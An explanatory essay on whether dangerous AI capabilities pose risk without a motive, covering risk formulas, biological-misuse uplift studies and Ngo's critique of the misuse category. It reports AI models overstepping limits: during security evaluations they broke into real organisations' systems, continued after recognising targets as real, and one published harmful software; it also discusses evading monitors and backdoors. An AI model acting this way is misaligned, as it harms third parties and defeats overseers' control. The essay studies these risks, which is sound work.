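# Whether dangerous AI capability is a risk without a goal-directed motive

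## Capability, motive, opportunity and risk

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a weapon. A system can have such an ability without any wish to use it. Some researchers count the ability as a risk in itself, while others hold that it becomes one only when a person or the system has a motive to use it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about wording, because "capability alone is dangerous" can mean at least three things.

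In the first half of 2026, the American company Anthropic offered its language model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers. Anthropic found in its own tests that the model could identify and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser "when directed by a user to do so". One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model could also turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit (working attack code) in hours instead of weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that it could combine partial exploits into a complete chain of attack.

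This capability causes harm only if something sets the model to work on a real target, the target still has the flaw, the safeguards around both the model and the target fail, and the break-in damages something that people depend on.

### The terms

*Capability* means what a system can do when set to a task, whether or not it ever does it. Mythos Preview had the capability to write exploits even when its users asked it only to tidy spreadsheets. *Propensity* means how likely a system is to act in a given way, given the ability and the chance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines it as what a system "tends" to do. Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview covered both. The company did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had observed "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", where "misaligned"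 means contrary to what developers and users wanted.

A *motive* is an aim that explains why an agent, human or artificial, performs an act. A propensity does not always come from a motive. For example, a model might leave passwords in its log files nine times out of ten without having any aim in doing so. A thief who gets a model to write an exploit for a bank's server has a motive that the model need not share.

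*Opportunity* covers the access, tools and lack of obstacles that an act requires. For attack code, much of it comes from the period when a flaw is public but many devices still lack the repair, which *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the "patch gap". Access to the model is another part. Partly because of the exploit results, Anthropic chose a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, over a general release. This reduced other people's opportunity to use the model's capability without changing the capability itself.

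The ability to write exploits is a *hazard*, something that could cause harm, however likely that is. *Risk* is the chance of a harm combined with its size. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For an exploit-writing model, exposure would cover the number and importance of the machines it can reach, and vulnerability would cover how poorly prepared their owners are. The same model therefore poses a small risk on a sealed test network and a large one on the open internet, though the hazard is the same. Incident reporting similarly distinguishes possible harm from actual harm. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a later and unreleased Anthropic system, Model 2, as a credible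 source of future harm that has caused none so far.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes between dangerous capabilities, which show the hazard in an assessment, and the system's propensity to use them, which bears on the likelihood of harm. This distinction works well for harm that the system starts. When a person orders the harm, its likelihood depends at least as much on who is asking as on the model's propensity to comply.

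### Two older formulas

Defence analysts have long said that threat equals capability times intent. Helen Greenhough, a doctoral student who has worked as such an analyst, traces the saying to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer. The original, as Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, quotes it, is more careful than the adage:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

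Under this formula, a government stops feeling threatened if either its rival's weapons or its rival's hostile intent falls to zero. Singer wanted to remove the weapons by transferring them to United Nations custody. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Both factors are estimates, so a government that misreads its rival's intent will misjudge the threat even if it counts the missiles correctly.

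Detectives use a similar list that adds opportunity. A reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, gives motive, means and opportunity as the three "indicators of suspicion" that many police forces apply to possible suspects. Means corresponds to capability, since it includes both tools and physical ability. Investigators use the list to sort people, not to measure anything. A chart of how police find an offender, in Texas State University's *Criminal Investigative Process*, places the three beside video, alibis and composite sketches. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive to win a conviction. Criminal law separates motive, the reason behind an act, from intent, the state of mind that makes a person liable for it. Singer's "intent" is a rival's readiness to do harm, and its role in his formula is the same as that of motive in the detective's list.

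### Why the product covers one route at a time

Together, the two formulas suggest that the chance of harm from a given actor is the chance that it has a motive, times the chance that it is capable given that motive, times the chance that it has an opportunity given both. If any of these chances is zero, the chance of harm is also zero.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, apply this reasoning to the danger of an AI system operating beyond effective human control. They note that Anthropic and the evaluator METR also discuss means, motive and opportunity in their 2026 risk reports. They use 29 tasks to score a model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and skill at evading monitoring, then multiply the three scores. Evasion is only part of opportunity, which also depends on how well people secure their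 systems. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in simulated scenarios. Capability alone could not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored similarly on it but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure.

This is decent evidence for treating risk as a product of these factors, at least for the route to harm the experiment covered. Each of the 20 scenarios combined a misaligned motive, a capability and a form of evasion, and a run counted as a failure only if the model both completed the risky objective and escaped the monitor. The experiment could not have detected harm without a misaligned motive, and Huang and colleagues set aside deliberate human misuse.

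An alibi clears one suspect but does not show that there was no crime, because somebody else may have had the means, motive and opportunity. Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, has the same limit because it concerned a single rival that had both the weapons and the intentions. With AI, the model can have the capability while a customer has the motive, so a model without a motive can still be a risk. Motive is not a factor in accidents, so its absence does not make them less likely.

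Total risk is therefore a sum, with a separate product inside each term:

Total risk = risk from a person's motive + risk with no motive + risk from an assigned task + risk from the system's own values

An exploit-writing model could do damage in several ways. A criminal could order an attack. A test exploit could spread from a laboratory network because someone configured a firewall badly, even though neither the model nor any person had a motive to cause harm. An agent asked to compile an ordinary report could break into a server to get a file it needs. Access to the server would then be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to achieve another goal. Or the system could attack because it values something its developers never meant it to value. Even then, it might not attack unless its chance of success reached a threshold probability, the lowest chance at which it prefers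 hostile action to cooperation.

This division adapts one from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts risks by structural features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. Its "misuse" category matches the route through a person's motive. "Mistakes", in which the system does not know that its output will do harm, and "structural risks", in which no single agent is at fault, belong to the route with no motive. "Misalignment", in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, covers harm from pursuing an assigned task and harm from the system's own values. Separating those two helps in cases like Mythos Preview, where Anthropic saw the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks but did not believe that dangerous goals lay behind them or that the behaviour significantly raised the risk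 of serious harm.

Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone adding up the risk from each route has to assign such an event to only one of them, or it will be counted twice. The sum also needs a term for harm that falls outside the listed routes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that one Anthropic risk report divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment between eight described pathways and any others. The report also divides that harm by whether the misalignment emerged naturally or someone engineered it.

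### A worked example

Suppose a company rents out an exploit-writing model for a year (all numbers here are invented). The model can certainly write the code, so the probability for capability is 1. The chance that a criminal makes a serious attempt to use it is 0.5. If so, the chance that the criminal gets past the company's access checks is 0.2, and the chance that the attack then finds an important target still unpatched is 0.3. Multiplying these gives a 0.03 chance of a break-in. If the break-in would cost 200 million dollars, the expected loss by this route is 6 million dollars. The table adds figures for the other routes, which are also invented.

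| Route | Chance in the year | Loss if it happens ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's motive | 0.03 | 200 | 6 |
| No motive | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| An assigned task | 0.04 | 25 | 1 |
| The system's own values | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7.5 |

The company faces an expected loss of 7.5 million dollars even though this model has no hostile values. Criminals account for four-fifths of that loss, so removing them would leave 1.5 million. Removing the model's ability to write exploits would bring every row to zero, because all the routes to harm depend on it, while each motive belongs to only one route. This is the main reason for treating capability differently from motive. Outside this example, however, reducing capability does not always reduce risk. Systems also do damage through incompetence, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the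 remedies for mistakes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue for the same pattern without assigning numbers. They hold that AGI, meaning future AI agents with general intelligence, would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if its goals were aligned with ours. They add that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. If so, the rows of the table are not independent, and work that lowers the figure for the system's own values may raise the figure for criminals.

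### Three claims in one phrase

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into 24 subdomains. One is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which is separate from the subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones. Its description lists three ways the capabilities may lead to mass harm: malicious people, system failure and misaligned systems. Its heading, however, suggests that possession is enough. The claim that "capability alone is dangerous" can be read in a different way for each of the three, and whether it holds depends on the reading. The frameworks do not settle on one reading. They attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions, and describe 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. These shares reflect what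 the frameworks discuss and do not measure how often harm occurs.

On one reading, an AI needs no motive of its own if someone with a harmful motive can reach it and get it to comply. Xiao and colleagues point out that a large fraction of real-world harm already comes from attacks on publicly known flaws, so a developer with many users can safely assume that some of them would attack a computer if they could. Capability and opportunity then determine how large the risk is. Developers reason this way when they write capability thresholds for misuse into their safety rules. Strictly speaking, though, capability alone does not create the risk, because a person supplies the motive.

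Accidents show that AI can cause harm without anyone having a motive, but capability alone is not enough, because the system must also be running and in a position to affect something. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it. The agent's authority over the grid matters at least as much as its abilities. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering works well where there is no adversary. That judgement does not cover structural risks, which can also cause harm without a motive. They call these a much bigger category, but set them aside because a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

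The phrase can also mean that nobody knows whether the system has a motive, which is a claim about evidence. The zero in the table's fourth row was assumed, and nobody can simply assume it for a real system. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview's goals is an estimate, as intent was in Singer's formula, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful behaviour. If the zero becomes one in a thousand, the expected loss rises by 10 million dollars, more than the other routes contribute together. Capability matters a great deal on this reading because it sets the size of the possible loss. But one in a hundred thousand would add only 100,000 dollars, and not knowing the motive gives no reason to prefer either figure. The claim justifies caution and a search for better evidence about the system's motive, but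 it does not establish that the risk is large.

The repository's supplement includes a stronger statement, drawn from two of the frameworks under review, that possession of dangerous capabilities "may itself be a sufficient condition" for loss of control. It does not explain how possession alone would have that effect. The sentences just before it describe a system that deceives people, gains resources and evades shutdown in pursuit of its goals. The system in that description has a motive, but it remains unclear whether anyone could have known about the motive beforehand.

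## When a person supplies the motive

Misuse is the clearest case of an AI doing harm without wanting to. A person intends the harm and uses the AI to cause it, and the AI need not have anything resembling an aim. Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a generative model of the kind used to design medicines. Such a model proposes molecules and scores them, normally penalising predicted toxicity, but Urbina and colleagues made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) gives the number as 40,000. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new structures with a higher predicted toxicity.

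King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, called the result a "wake-up call" for drug companies. The experiment showed that redirecting a medical tool towards harm took little more than changing a sign in its objective. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so it did not show that any of the new ones would work as a weapon, and an attacker would still have to make and deliver a substance. Any motive came from the people using the model, which had no bad inclination for better training to correct.

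Tools of this sort are now common. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models in biology, and small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that someone could take a model that designs antibodies against a virus and use it to make the virus more dangerous. Such models also replace some laboratory trial and error with predictions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses.

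That project needed expert researchers, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubts that a novice could soon do anything similar with a human pathogen. But the design stage is getting easier to carry out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language-model agents that can run some design workflows by themselves. These agents open the tools to more people and let experts test far more designs.

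### Distance to harm

How dangerous a tool is depends on who has it. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's resources and expertise to a ladder for reaching it. Few actors start at the bottom. A trained virologist or an army already has many of the rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones, for instance by writing code or working out why an experiment failed. It can't provide others, such as centrifuges, and someone without those is hardly any closer to a bomb even if a model explains uranium enrichment.

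When a person supplies the motive, the risk an AI system adds should be measured by how much more that person can do with it than with the tools they already have. Researchers call this added ability "uplift". If a novice asks for a procedure that any university library has, the answer adds almost no risk, however alarming it looks. The same model may add a great deal of risk when it helps a laboratory insider who lacks one skill.

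The result also depends on what the model is compared with. The AI company Reflection had novices plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using an early version of its new model, Beam, and others using an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, although the sample was small and included a significant outlier. An existing model is a sensible comparison for deciding whether to release Beam. But if every developer compares its model only with those already on the market, each release can look harmless while the total help novices get, compared with having no AI, keeps growing.

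### How many people are willing, and how many succeed

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on one kind of misuse. The attacker is an individual, or a group of up to five, who makes a virus in order to start an epidemic. If the number of willing people stays the same, the risk that AI adds is roughly:

Added attacks = people with access × share willing × share newly able to succeed

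Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and could afford the equipment to make a virus. In a given year, about 0.03 in a million of them would try to make one as a weapon, or 0.6 people across the whole group. Without AI, 1 per cent of the group could make a virus in a laboratory, and Righetti considers a future AI that raises this to 11 per cent. Only a third of those capable would also get the materials, set up a workspace and avoid detection. Multiplying 0.6 by the extra ten percentage points and by one third gives 0.02 additional attacks a year, or one every fifty years.

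The table applies the same arithmetic to all three of Righetti's groups. It also includes the assumption that, with AI, the willing share doubles among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

| Group | Willing people per year, no AI | Willing people per year, with AI | Chance of success, no AI | Chance of success, with AI | Attacks per 1,000 years, no AI | Attacks per 1,000 years, with AI |
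|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 0.045 | 0.045 | 13% | 27% | 6 | 12 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 2 | 44 |
| Everyone else with the money | 2 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.7 | 13 |
| Total | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 8.7 | 69 |

Without AI, fewer than three people a year try to carry out an attack, and nearly all of them fail. Biologists with doctorates account for more than two-thirds of the successful attacks, though they are few. With AI, science and engineering graduates account for most of the risk, and the total rises to 69 attacks per thousand years. It would have risen to about 41 if the share of people willing to attack had stayed fixed, so the assumption about motive affects the estimate considerably.

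About one attack in five would grow into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, so the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.17 per cent without AI and 1.4 per cent with it. Righetti's own totals, from simulations that vary every input, are 0.15 and about 1 per cent. The median estimates from a panel of six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. All these figures are uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent, and nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack.

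### What happened in a real laboratory

The AI in that calculation is hypothetical. The largest public test of real systems is a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

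The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In that group 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other, and the completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

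So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result extends to 2.6 times the success rate of the internet group. At that upper limit, about 17 per cent of the AI group would have succeeded, a rise close to the ten points in Righetti's scenario, though on easier tasks. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but it cannot exclude a moderately large one. It also supplied the materials and the laboratory, so it measured skill separately from the other things an attacker needs.

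The result's implications for later models depend on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better written advice will help them only a little. If the advice was wrong, a better model could change the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, which began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this stage, 12 of whom went on to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent.

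The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This weakens the view that manual skill was the main barrier, but it does not show that correct advice would have brought the others up to 41 per cent, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

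Newer evidence comes mostly from tasks done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to work on problems that didn't require a laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But two earlier studies in the same review, an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise in attack planning, detected no significant benefit.

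AI agents may also take over part of the physical work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every agent they tested beat the median human expert on three tasks, one of which was writing code for a laboratory robot. When they ran one model's scripts on a real robot, the robot assembled DNA correctly. A novice's clumsiness matters less when a machine does the handling. None of this evidence replaces a new trial with people in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but its report on Beam contains no results from them.

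### Catastrophe without an agent in the machine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith attributes the existential danger from AI to systems that have advanced capabilities, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would bring. One reply is that a person can supply the goal-directed planning and the understanding of power, so a catastrophe requires only advanced capability from the AI.

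The argument is based on a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips converts everything, including people, into paperclips. In the adapted version, the system carries out tasks extremely well but has no strategy of its own. An ambitious person writes the plans, guides it through each decision that needs judgement, hides what it is doing and runs it at increasing scale. If this ends with everyone else permanently under that person's control, humanity has lost its future just as it would if the AI had seized power itself. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, is a smaller precedent. It had no goals, and its makers did all of the planning.

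An obvious objection is that the person and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so his account of the danger stands. This seems logically right, and "without agency" can only mean without agency in the machine. The reply is that it still matters in practice whether the agency is in the person or the machine. Police and courts know how to deal with human conspirators, who have to communicate and move money in ways that others can notice. A person can also direct only so many systems at once, which puts a limit on the scale of the harm that would not apply to an AI acting by itself.

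The argument also holds that advanced capability may arrive well before strategic planning, so misuse would be the first threat. That looked more plausible when AI systems mainly answered questions. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Models are learning to plan over long tasks as they gain other capabilities, which leaves less time in which only people could do the planning.

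Another weakness of the argument is the size of the harm. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic of this kind is 2.5 million deaths, with 10 million at the upper end. That would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. To reach the existential scale, the argument needs an attacker who can take and hold power over everyone else. Governments and large organisations fit that description much better than solitary terrorists.

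### Few attackers, many obstacles

The figures above suggest why capability alone has not already produced such attacks. Very few people want to start an epidemic. Anthropic acknowledges that some users have asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, according to MIT Technology Review, but asking a question takes far less effort than months of secret work. Righetti estimates, from studies of past plots and other evidence, that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent a year. Many would turn to something easier, such as conventional explosives.

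Skill is only one obstacle among several, so forecasters expect a large gain in skill to produce a much smaller gain in risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists about the laboratory trial before its results were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Learning the result lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a repeat in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they put the chance at 0.7 per cent, roughly double the 0.3 per cent they gave if AI made no difference.

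However, wider access and rising capability can increase both the number of people who attempt an attack and the share who succeed. Developers can copy software at almost no cost, so a capability that once belonged to a few laboratories can reach millions of people, including the rare person who wants to use it for harm. Shortening a task also keeps some of the less determined from giving up. If an AI cut a year's work to three months, Righetti's estimates imply that four times as many would-be attackers would persist to the end. AI also helps with obstacles other than laboratory skill. Liu and colleagues found that agents beat experts at three tasks, including getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

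Computer crime has fewer of these barriers. There are many attackers, they can work entirely online, and they don't need a sterile workspace. A widely released model that can write exploits would therefore cause harm more often than an equally skilled biology model, though probably less harm per attack.

Sources also disagree about which people to worry about. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more than help to novices and comes sooner. In the table, experts account for most of the risk without AI and novices for most of it with AI, but this follows from the assumption that AI raises the graduates' chance of success elevenfold and only doubles the biologists'. If current models help trained people much more than beginners, trials with beginners will understate the danger. Righetti leaves out states and larger groups, and calls the estimate a probable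 lower bound on the total biological risk.

### Ngo's objection to the category

So far, the person has supplied the motive and the AI the capability. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubted that real disasters would fit this division. An AI might, for example, give one group of people exactly what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they do not care about or own. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

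His argument starts from the fact that AI systems are becoming agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful on its own. From then on, it behaves much like an agent that set out to do the harm unprompted. The technical defences overlap too. Monitoring users takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring models. Detecting a model that an attacker has secretly trained to misbehave on a certain signal (a backdoor) is much the same problem as detecting one that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other aims. And a person who finds words that get a model past its safeguards is doing what one AI might do to another through a hidden message.

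Ngo objects that "misuse" covers cases that call for opposite policies. If the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, restricting openly available models makes sense. But states have built the worst such weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so open models might help defenders more. He proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders usually don't need to know which members are in charge.

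He is persuasive about detection and about the variety of human attackers. Misuse includes harmful requests from the public and from government or company chiefs, and a model's refusals may not stop a chief who has the authority to remove them. The proposal works less well for prevention. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, training a model to follow its users more faithfully reduces the danger from the model's own aims but can increase the danger from its users' aims. A security team that catches an agent copying files from a server should stop it before asking who wanted the files. The developer has to find out afterwards, because closing a customer's account will not remove an aim that came from training, and a customer who wanted the files can try another model after this one is retrained.

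## When nobody intends the harm

Such an investigation sometimes finds that nobody wanted the harm. An AI system can do damage by making an error or misjudging its situation, and many systems that each work as their owners wish can together produce a result that no one chose. *Dangerous Capabilities*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, compares a powerful system without bad intentions to a child Superman who does not know his own strength and breaks a friend's hand by shaking it. Examining the child's brain would not reveal the danger, because it also depends on how fragile the friend's hand is. Similarly, a model could still be dangerous after its developer had removed every trace of deceit and power-seeking.

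### A test with an open connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It had begun looking for such cases after OpenAI reported that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and identifies three incidents across six of them.

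Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise that an outside company, Irregular, had built. In these exercises, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to look. When the search for the flag led to real systems, the models treated those systems as part of the exercise and attacked them. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

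The models did not escape from the test, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on that point. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review counted every run in which a model could have found an open connection, whether or not it did, so that figure doesn't show how often a model attacks once it finds one.

The models' false belief that they were in a simulation explains much of what happened. The prompt had told them so, and breaking into a machine, which is a crime in the real world, would have been harmless there. Similarly, an actor who fires a gun on a film set after the props department has said it holds blanks may kill someone without being violent or even careless. Anthropic concluded that the difference between acceptable and harmful behaviour can depend on whether a model understands its situation correctly.

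Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises the company's testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas a model that relies on the false statement may assume that every real website it reaches is simulated.

### How the models behaved when the targets looked real

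The three incidents involved three models, from oldest to newest: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, and an unreleased research model. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 came close to recognising this but reasoned its way back to the idea that it was in a simulation. The research model recognised that its target was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible improvement from one model to the next.

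In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that undermined this reading. It also reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. For the three original incidents, researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, often after editing the evidence, and counted what the models did next.

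| Model | Runs | How its written reasoning described the target | What it did in the incident | What reliably stopped it in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued | An explicit message prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | Continued until the session ended | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet |
| Research model | 1 | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real |
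| Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Part of the exercise | Continued after failing to quit | Not tested |

The research model's decision to stop was unusual. When researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs. It might have stopped later in the others. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of the runs would end within about 120 actions. But if the model has settled on continuing in the runs that go on, the attack could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

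Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was authorised to access the company's system. When researchers interrupted it to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, but it always backed down when they asked who had authorised it. After researchers added a record showing that the business was long established, the model acted against the target in 67 per cent of re-runs, compared with 69 per cent before. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and most of those cases were limited to reading. A more forceful message from the user reduced it to zero.

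Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. Early in its run, it wrote in its reasoning that the planned step would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It later decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which was the correct date. It then published harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the systems as real in its reasoning about 1 per cent of the time.

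The researchers then strengthened the evidence that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. At least in this experiment, correcting the model's belief did not make it less likely to go ahead. The share of re-runs in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

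### No goal of its own

Anthropic reported in July that it had seen no model "pursuing a goal of its own". The evidence was that every model kept working on the flag it had been asked to find, and none copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to get out of the test. In September, after closer study, it kept this conclusion and added that the models had not worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. Axios drew the same inference about the OpenAI case.

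Two further observations support this, because a model that wanted to break into companies would have had little reason to quit. After the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, it tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the testing software kept it running. And when researchers gave the research model an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model took it every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

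That rules out one kind of motive, but it doesn't make the incidents pure accidents. The actor on the film set would have put the gun down if someone had shown him a live round, whereas Opus 4.7 had the equivalent information and carried on in all four runs. In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the open connection and to two faults in the models. These were "biased reasoning", which is reading the evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and "recklessness", which is persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. In July, the company had said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It now regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

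Recklessness in this sense lies between accident and intent. A driver who speeds through a village isn't trying to hit anyone, but a collision there wouldn't be just bad luck. False belief explains how each incident began, but it is a much weaker explanation of why Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 continued. The misconfigured connection wasn't essential either, since Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test that provided internet access on purpose. When risks are added up by route, these incidents fall partly under harm with no motive and partly under harm from an assigned task. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes a security executive, Kok Tin Gan, who thinks such behaviour is unsurprising if people give an AI a goal and let it choose the means.

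The source of the bias remains unclear, and Anthropic found no single cause. Much of the models' training takes place in imitation websites and applications, where the conclusion "this is a simulation" is usually correct, so they may assume this whenever they are unsure. Anthropic did find that a model's recent activity can outweigh an instruction. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of re-runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of the model's work had followed it.

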